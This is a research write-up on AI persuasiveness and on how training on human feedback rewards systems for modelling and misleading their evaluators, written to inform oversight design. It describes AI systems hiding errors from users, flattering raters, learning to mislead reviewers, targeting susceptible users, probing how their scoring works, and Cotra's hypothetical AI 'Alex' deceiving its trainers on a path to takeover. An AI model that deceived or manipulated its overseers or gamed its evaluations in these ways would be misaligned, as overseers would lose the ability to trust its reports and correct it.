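If an AI system can persuade people just as well without knowing anything about them, developers gain little by withholding that knowledge. Researchers have measured how much AI systems change people's minds, usually by asking participants how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. These experiments measure all persuasion, including honest argument as well as manipulation.

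Only the experiments that compare messages tailored to the reader with generic ones directly show what knowledge of the reader adds. The others compare more capable models with less capable ones, or AI systems with human persuaders. An AI might beat every human persuader because it knows more about tax policy, for example, without knowing anything about the person it is talking to.

### Tailored and generic messages

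Early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants in total and found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit the reader's psychological profile had significantly more influence than generic ones. But in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a large randomized experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's political messages persuaded people about equally well whether or not it tailored them to the reader's demographic attributes. Using more attributes did not help.

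Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that their result may have arisen because the most persuasive argument for a policy is much the same for everyone, or because GPT-4 may predict the beliefs of small demographic groups poorly. After Matz and a colleague objected, they agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that the result did not show that tailoring cannot work, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

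In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants each debate another participant or GPT-4 live for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side afterward, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

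| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% compares a machine that has personal data with a human who does not, so it combines two differences. To estimate what the data added for GPT-4, we can divide one set of odds by the other:

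$$\frac{1 + 0.812}{1 + 0.219} \approx 1.49$$

The data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The original article reported that this gain was statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and reported that it was not (*P* = 0.07). The confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personal data might have added nothing or more than doubled the odds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still mistakenly cites the larger figure, 81.2%, as evidence of the "decisive role of personalization".

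A much larger set of experiments gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the conversation:

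- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age and party affiliation.
- They gave the same information to a reward model, which then picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, tailoring moved participants 0.43 points further towards the model's position (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Since an average conversation moved people 9.4 points, personal information accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. This is consistent with the result from Salvi and colleagues, whose confidence interval includes small gains.

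Experiments with donations have had mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short charity appeals and let them give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different sort of person. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, appeals tailored to the reader did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones received 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

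GPT-4.5's appeals were the same in both experiments, but the human writers in the second wrote for people like themselves. This may explain some of the gain, although tailoring did not help human appeals significantly more than it helped GPT-4.5's. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic appeals 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and those tailored to someone unlike them 4.55. A persuader with the wrong profile may therefore do worse than one with no profile.

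### Reading a listener's pulse

The largest reported gain comes from a small experiment with information that people do not choose to give. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much these signals had varied during each turn.

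Before participants knew about this, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the data (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

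However, the data may not have caused the difference. The researchers also told the model to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone, but only in the conversations where it had the data. The model also asked fewer questions in those conversations, so participants may have responded to a more assertive style.

In a preliminary test, judges noticed adaptation to emotion 99.6% of the time when the model had both the data and the instruction, but only 15.1% of the time when it had the instruction alone. The model seems to have used the data, but this does not show that it identified anyone's emotions correctly. A better control would keep the instruction and give the model another participant's heartbeat. If the model were just as persuasive, knowledge of the listener would not explain the effect.

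### More capable and better-trained models

More capable models tend to be more persuasive, but this does not show that they know their readers better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2024) that each increase in model size brought a smaller gain in the persuasiveness of single political messages. In the 2025 experiments, the gain in conversations was steadier. The table compares that gain with the effects of other changes in the same experiments.

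| Change | Extra shift in attitude, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a reward model choose replies, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| Letting GPT-4o hold a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 |
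| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the 3.50-point gain presumably comes from differences in later training. Among commercial models, whose later training varied widely, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

The reward model is especially relevant to withholding because it is a behavioural model of people in general. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people would change their minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The open-source models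 gained about five times as much from this data on how thousands of strangers had responded to arguments as models gained on average from information about the person in the conversation.

### AI against human persuaders

By May 2025, studies comparing AI and human persuaders had not shown either to be clearly more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. Only the debates by Salvi and colleagues included personal data, so the average provides almost no evidence about the effect of tailoring.

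Newer models have done better, even against experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three experiments, an AI or a human tried to persuade someone to support a UK policy. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The top performers could win up to £1,000. The researchers measured effects relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

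| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Further effect of AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those in the control group, while people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

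The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, and did not test how much it gained from knowing about the person it was talking to. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

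Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would not help a transit panel much, because the panel might vote the same afternoon.

### Factual claims and accuracy

The number of factual claims also helps explain the 2025 results. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to count 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations and a second model with web search to rate their accuracy. Across the eight persuasion strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, while some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

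Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the March version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, models made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% were inaccurate. An average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

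False claims were probably a side effect of making more claims, and they do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a large open-source model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive either.

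That is only partly reassuring, because false claims seem to work about as well as true ones. In the 2026 contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had lied. A system that learns to make as many claims as possible may therefore mislead people without planning to.

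### Why results on tailoring differ

One likely reason is that most of the profiles contained little useful information. A profile that lists a woman as 52, employed and a Democratic voter doesn't include her reasons for disliking school uniforms. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 experiments, giving some models the participant's own reasons increased their persuasive effect by less than a point.

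The models may have gained so little from being given these reasons because they could learn them during the conversation anyway. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, someone complains that protests block traffic and bother his friends. The AI infers that practical arguments will work better on him than abstract ones and changes its approach. A "generic" persuader therefore stops being generic as it learns about the person. Preventing this is harder than withholding a profile, since anyone who argues with the system tells it something about themselves.

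Tailoring also adds less when the generic message is already good. In both of Caffier and colleagues' experiments, readers engaged more with human-written appeals that suited them, but tailoring made no significant difference for GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5's generic appeals also did better than the human-written ones, so there may have been less room for improvement.

The experiments were also short. A persuader that sends one message, or talks to a stranger for nine minutes, has little chance to use what it knows about the person. A system that worked with the same overseer for a year could learn which arguments had persuaded her before, but none of these experiments tested a relationship of that kind.

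Finally, the experiments measured different outcomes. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) asked readers to rate how persuasive real political ads were, and found that they gave higher ratings to ads whose appeal to open people matched their own openness to experience. But a reader can rate an ad highly without changing their mind.

People can also change their minds without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 people to take actions such as signing real petitions. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not get the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the increase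 in support and the increase in signatures was only 0.05. Telling a model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures.

A comparison of 15 versions is too small to rule out a moderate link between attitudes and actions. Still, the small effect of personal information on political attitudes may not hold for actions, such as signing off on a tunnel. Caffier and colleagues measured an action, but only ten cents were at stake.

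### What no experiment isolates

Every AI in these experiments was a language model trained on large amounts of human text, so none of the experiments tested a persuader that lacked general knowledge of people. Even the smallest model in the 2025 experiments, with half a billion parameters, was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. A model writing a generic message can therefore still draw on what it has learned about how people argue, what they fear and which examples they find convincing.

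Comparing larger models with smaller ones doesn't show how much knowledge of people adds to persuasiveness. A larger model usually knows more about people, but also more about hospitals, taxes and grammar, so its extra persuasiveness could come from any of these. The poor results for techniques from psychology don't show it either, because a model told only to be persuasive can still use psychology.

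In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones 51.1% of the time when both suited the reader's personality. When the ads instead used general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, people preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. These results don't show that general knowledge of people is worth more than personal knowledge, because both compare AI with human writers, who knew the same principles, and only the second experiment combined text with pictures.

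The closest evidence comes from the choice game in which Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered simulated players much better when it had trained on a model of human choices. A general model of human behaviour can therefore help a lot in a simple game with many turns, but it is unclear how far this applies to written arguments.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same engineering material, give only one of them additional text about people, and have both defend the same designs to human reviewers. However, even the other model would need some human-written text to learn to write. Researchers could instead compare a system limited to filling in a fixed table of measurements with one that can write freely, although free writing also lets a system explain more.

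### What this implies for withholding

The evidence suggests that withholding a short profile of an overseer would remove only a small part of a system's persuasive power. In the earlier example of 1,000 transit designs, an approved design had an 80% chance of being good when 10% of the bad designs passed. If a profile helped 11% of the bad designs pass, that chance would fall to 79%. This is only an illustration, because a one-point change in attitude is not the same as a one-point change in the share of bad designs a panel approves.

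The AI in these experiments never had a detailed record of what an overseer had approved, misunderstood or failed to check, so the results are much weaker evidence about the effect of such a record. It would be more useful for hiding a fault than the overseer's age or politics. Since the transit system can do its work without knowing who sits on the panel, it makes sense to withhold even the short profile, but the developers should not expect this to make the system much less persuasive.

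Nobody has measured how much general knowledge of people adds to an AI system's persuasive power. Withholding that knowledge might greatly reduce the system's power to persuade, but there is reason to doubt that it would remove most of it. If persuasion depends largely on the number of factual claims, a system that knew only about soil, concrete and costs could still overwhelm a panel with claims about its tunnel. It would not need to understand why long reports impress people, especially if its developers had trained it on which reports won approval.

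Developers can address this part of the risk without withholding anything, by limiting how much the system writes and how fast. In the contests with human experts, such a limit removed the AI's whole advantage over the best debaters. A panel would still have to check the claims in a short report, because the AI remained as persuasive as those debaters and participants in these experiments could rarely tell which claims were false. A panel that reads only short reports may also miss facts it needs.

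## How training on human feedback rewards modelling the evaluator

Training on human feedback can make a system better at influencing its overseers, even if its developers don't intend this. Raters sometimes give high scores to bad work, and a system that can predict when they will do this scores better than one that only does the work well. The training therefore favours systems that model their raters.

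### Quality and error in a rating

We can write a rating as

$$R = Q + E$$

where *Q* is the true quality of the output and *E* is the rater's error, which is positive when the rater thinks too well of it. Suppose a transit panel marks six designs out of ten, with these invented results.

| Design | True quality | Panel's error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 6 | +3 | 9 |
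| D | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| E | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| F | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The panel's errors add up to zero, so its ratings are right on average. But it will choose design C, which it overrates by three points, over design A, which is two points better. Choosing the highest-rated design favours good designs, but also designs that the panel overrates.

Both effects grow with the number of designs. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-rated of 10 designs will be 1.1 points better than a typical design, and the panel will overrate it by 1.1 points. For the best-rated of 1,000 designs, both figures are 2.3 points.

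Now suppose the system writes 50 drafts and submits only one. The rating depends on what the system can predict about its own drafts. The table gives averages relative to a typical draft.

| What the system can predict | Rating | True quality | Panel's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| The panel's error | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Both | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

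Training on human approval can make approval weaker evidence of quality, because it rewards a system for predicting the panel's errors. A system that can predict these errors but cannot tell a good design from a bad one is rated as highly as a system that judges designs perfectly but cannot predict the errors. A system that can do both gets the highest rating, although its designs are worse than those of the system that predicts only quality. If the errors were half as large, predicting them would still raise the rating of a perfect judge of designs by 0.27 points and lower the quality of its designs by 0.24.

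Evaluators' errors make it useful to model them only if the errors are predictable. If a panel member ticks the wrong box by accident, a model of her won't help. Even a predictable error may be exploitable without modelling anyone if all the raters share it, as the simulated robot hand's fake grasp showed.

A model of the rater becomes useful when raters make different errors. Suppose half the panel prefers trams and half prefers buses, and each member adds a point to reports that take their side and subtracts a point from the others. A system that always praises trams gains nothing on average, while one that works out which side its reader is on and takes it gains a point every time.

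### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes a similar problem. He imagines training an AI to make money for him and to answer questions, such as why Alice has just wired him $1,000. The training uses only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants it to tell him about the merger.

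An AI could do well in this training by honestly putting what it knows into words, which Christiano calls the intended policy. It could also do well by predicting what a person would answer. This is a case of what he calls the instrumental policy, which answers questions well only because that earns a good score. The two policies differ when people would be wrong, but they give the same answers to questions that people get right, so the training cannot separate them.

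Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses a diamond on a pedestal to illustrate the difference between an AI that reports what it knows and one that predicts people's answers. If the diamond is still there, both AIs say "yes" when asked whether it is. If the diamond is gone but people would see exactly the same thing, the first AI says "no" and the second still says "yes".

Christiano argues that training might produce an AI that predicts people's answers rather than one that answers honestly, partly because the training data may contain mistakes. If people answered a question wrongly, an AI that predicts their answer matches the data better than an honest one.

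The AI may also already have a model of people, perhaps because its main task requires one. It can reuse that model to predict their answers, whereas to answer honestly it must learn to translate its knowledge into ordinary language. In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Describing the AI's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits. The rules for translating it honestly take another 10,000, but the instructions for finding people's likely answers within it take only 1,000. If training favours simpler solutions, it will favour predicting what people would say.

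A reader of that post questioned whether counting bits makes sense for neural networks, because training adjusts a network gradually rather than choosing among all possible networks. This is a good reason not to treat the numbers as a forecast, but the argument depends only on the weaker and plausible claim that training tends to reuse what a network has already learned.

Another reader objected that there is no "real" answer for the AI to give, only answers that are more or less useful to people. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but he thought it was clearly different from imitating people, who can be mistaken or manipulated. In his example, an AI says that no one entered a data centre, when in fact someone entered and then altered the surveillance logs to hide it. The reader replied that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorized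 person". Such ambiguities exist, but they do not make the AI's answer acceptable when someone has altered the logs to hide their entry.

A rater's mistake pushes an AI towards predicting people only if the AI notices the mistake and learns that it scores better by repeating it. Suppose a rater counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind a table. If the AI misses the chair too, its honest count will match the rater's. If it notices the chair, it has to leave it out to match the rater's count. More capable systems will notice more of their raters' mistakes, so the same data could become more harmful as systems improve.

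Scoring the AI in some other way does not remove the problem, because the AI might learn to predict whatever the new score rewards. Withholding human models would help with the second of Christiano's reasons, since the AI would have no model of people to reuse. But the data would still contain mistakes, so the AI would still be rewarded for learning about the people who made them. Christiano considered hiding information about people but concluded that this would be hard in practice.

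Christiano's impression in 2021 was that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected sufficiently capable models to learn to answer honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a model might learn to deceive people instead. In the scenario in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a company uses human feedback to train an AI called Alex on many kinds of task, until it can do scientific research by itself. By then Alex understands how the company trains it and the psychology of the people involved. These people make systematic errors, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher reward than honesty, and Alex can tell when. Cotra argues that training would push Alex to always appear safe while sometimes manipulating people.

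She assumes that the company races to build the most powerful AI it can, that human feedback is enough to train such an AI, and that the company takes only obvious precautions. She makes these assumptions to see what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover, and does not claim that the company would really behave this way. This particular route to a takeover depends on Alex's knowledge of psychology, so withholding that knowledge would block the route unless Alex worked it out for itself.

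### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters also make errors because they cannot see everything a system does. A person who asks an AI to install software may see only a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on human feedback rewards in such cases.

They assume that the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever outcome seems better under that belief. Write *J* for how well a system really does on average, and *J* with the subscript "obs" for how well it appears to do. Then

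$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

where *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the system's work and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Ordinary human feedback training maximizes how well the system appears to do.

If the system that appears best to the rater is not the one that really is best, it appears better than the best system but is worse. According to the equation, the rater must then overestimate it more than the best system, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation, because the system does better in training by making its work look better than it is. They call the smaller underestimation overjustification, because the system gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, provided that what happens fully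 determines what the rater sees.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user and a hidden one −6, because she doesn't know to fix it. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI hid a failure and 1 − *p* that it did nothing, which is worth 0. The empty log therefore looks worth −6*p* to her. That is better than −5 if *p* is below 5/6 (about 83%), so training will then favour hiding failures. In their experiments with simulated users, the AI switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

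An AI learns to overjustify its work when the evaluator is too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the user suspects that a missing message means the AI skipped the installation. The AI then learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who uses her whole weekly hour with her adviser to prove how hard she worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

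The theorem does not require the AI to model the user, since an AI that always hides its errors may score well enough. But some users are more suspicious than others. An AI that could estimate how suspicious each user is would hide its failures from trusting users and admit them to suspicious ones, and it would score better than an AI that always hid them or always admitted them. A system gets the same advantage from knowing which panel members like trams.

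One remedy is to correct for what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple settings with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three of the four settings, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Developers would need a psychological model of each rater to do this with real people. They could keep it in the part of training that interprets ratings, but a model that shows where a rater is wrong would also be very useful for misleading her. Even a perfect model may not be enough. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, no amount of feedback will show whether the user prefers that setting.

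Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI assistant might sometimes limit what a person sees even when it shares her goals. For example, if she makes more mistakes with complete information than with a summary, a helpful assistant might give her only the summary. To do this, it would need to know how she makes mistakes. An overseer who discovers that a system has left something out therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the system meant to mislead her.

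### Early experiments with language models

The best-known evidence that human feedback rewards flattery comes from work on sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when users said they liked it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

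The researchers then looked for the source of this behaviour in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

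A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with the mistaken user, and a reward model picked the most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred this answer to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the answer that agreed with the user 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

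Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing the best-rated of many outputs. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used the reward model to choose among them. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always rates truthful answers highest. The difference is due to the reward model's errors, since both scorers chose from the same kind of answers.

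But optimization did not always increase sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from a model that had not been told to flatter, two forms of sycophancy became less common. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human feedback was probably one cause among several.

Agreeing with a rater is a fairly simple way to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined whether training on human feedback also makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained a language model to answer questions about texts and to write programs, two tasks whose answers they could check automatically. People with relevant expertise then judged answers from before and after the training. If approval rises much more than correctness, the training has mostly improved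 how the answers look. The researchers also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only problems the model got wrong both before and after training to keep the comparison fair. They concluded that the training had made the model better at misleading people on both tasks, although nobody had intended it to.

In the same year, Williams and colleagues reported that language models trained on users' feedback can learn to target susceptible users. This is harder to notice than general manipulation because the other users see nothing wrong. Suppose a manipulative reply gains five rating points with 2 users in 100 but loses one point with the other 98. A model that manipulates everyone loses 0.88 points on average, so training will discourage it. A model that recognizes the two susceptible users and manipulates only them gains 0.1 points on average. Developers who sample a few dozen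 conversations will probably miss it.

### The GPT-4o update and newer models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The problem had reached a major product despite the company's tests. ChatGPT's users can give a reply a thumbs up or down, and Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to use such feedback in training. A user who enjoys a compliment may well approve a reply that a more careful rater would reject. However, the withdrawal alone does not show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

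More recent research suggests that ratings are a weaker cause of sycophancy than the early experiments implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so they counted "inappropriate agreement", in which a model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or questioned. A language model did the counting and agreed with human judges on about 92% of test cases.

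Three collections of human ratings differ in how strongly people preferred agreeable answers. In one from Anthropic, which Sharma and colleagues used, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a newer collection called Community Alignment, with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. For false claims about morality or personal relationships, users of the public site Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

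So the pressure to flatter depends a good deal on who rates the answers and what developers ask the raters to do. This is encouraging, because developers can choose their raters and check the data before training. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these ratings. A small preference could still have a large effect on a system that optimizes hard for it, as the example with 50 drafts suggests.

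The same researchers found a larger effect when models had information about the user. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement, and in some runs put a one-paragraph description of the user before the message. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), and by 7 on average. A description of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to the information about this user. They also agreed inappropriately more than twice as often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement as with users who seemed open to it.

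The effect of the description of the user fell from 7 points to 3.9 when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics separated it from the message. The users were invented, so these figures do not show how often models flatter real people. They do show that knowledge of a particular person can affect flattery more than it affected political persuasion in the experiments where a short profile added less than half a point out of 100. An overseer who wants an honest second opinion from a system therefore has a good reason not to give it her profile.

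Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers can therefore create the problem by training for warmth, even if no rater ever prefers a false answer.

### Automatic scoring

Automatic scorers, which developers might use to avoid human error, make errors too. The equation for ratings applies to them in the same way, but a different kind of knowledge raises the score.

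| Scorer | Errors that can raise a score | Knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|
| People | Faults they overlook and beliefs they like to hear confirmed | How those people judge |
| A reward model fitted to ratings | The raters' shared errors, plus its own | How raters judge, and where the reward model differs from them |
| A language model with written criteria | Badly worded criteria and the model's own mistakes | What such a model accepts, which may resemble what people accept |
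| Tests of a computer program | Cases that the tests leave out | Which cases programmers usually test |
| A checker of mathematical proofs | Very few | Very little beyond mathematics |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the third kind of scorer. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a language model reward flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write marking criteria for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they also used criteria that favoured the opposite of each value.

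They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a language model that applied these criteria. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for models trained with neutral criteria. The gap between the first two groups was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end.

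The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The results do not show that the trained models represented the scorer, since a general habit of agreeing would be enough to produce them. But they do show that removing people from the scoring does not remove the pressure to flatter them if the criteria reward flattery.

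There is some evidence that capable systems also try to learn about the scorer itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had tried to find out how their evaluation was scored. A system can do this without knowing anything about people, for example when the scorer is a program.

The choice of automatic scorer therefore matters to developers who want to withhold human models. A language model that reads design reports has learned from human writing, so a system that learns what scores well with it may also learn something about what convinces a human panel. A company that designs train brakes could instead score each design by its stopping distance in a simulation. The system might then learn to exploit faults in the simulation, and its brakes could fail on wet rails. Engineers could look for such faults by testing the brakes on a real track,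 and what the system had learned about the simulation would not help it persuade them that the brakes were safe.

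## Which oversight and alignment methods need a model of humans

Most proposed methods for getting AI systems to do what people want use a model of humans. Developers who withhold human models have to give up these methods or find versions that work without human models. How much they lose depends on where the model is. Some methods put it in the system itself, and others put it in the training setup. A few only require the developers to know something about people, which withholding does not prevent.

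### Inferring what people want from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what people want from what they do, by finding a reward that would explain their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from a given reward to behaviour that earns it. A transit operator could use the inverse method to learn from a month of journeys how much commuters value speed, comfort and low fares.

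This requires an assumption about how choices depend on wants. The usual one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but not always. If *V(a)* is the value of option *a* to a person, the probability that she chooses it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake. With only two options, A and B, the formula rearranges to

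$$V(A) - V(B) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose a commuter takes the tram on 73% of days and the bus on the rest. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the tram is worth 1 more to her than the bus if β is 1, and 2 more if β is 0.5. Her journeys fit both values, so the system's estimate of her preference depends on β, its assumption about how carefully she chooses.

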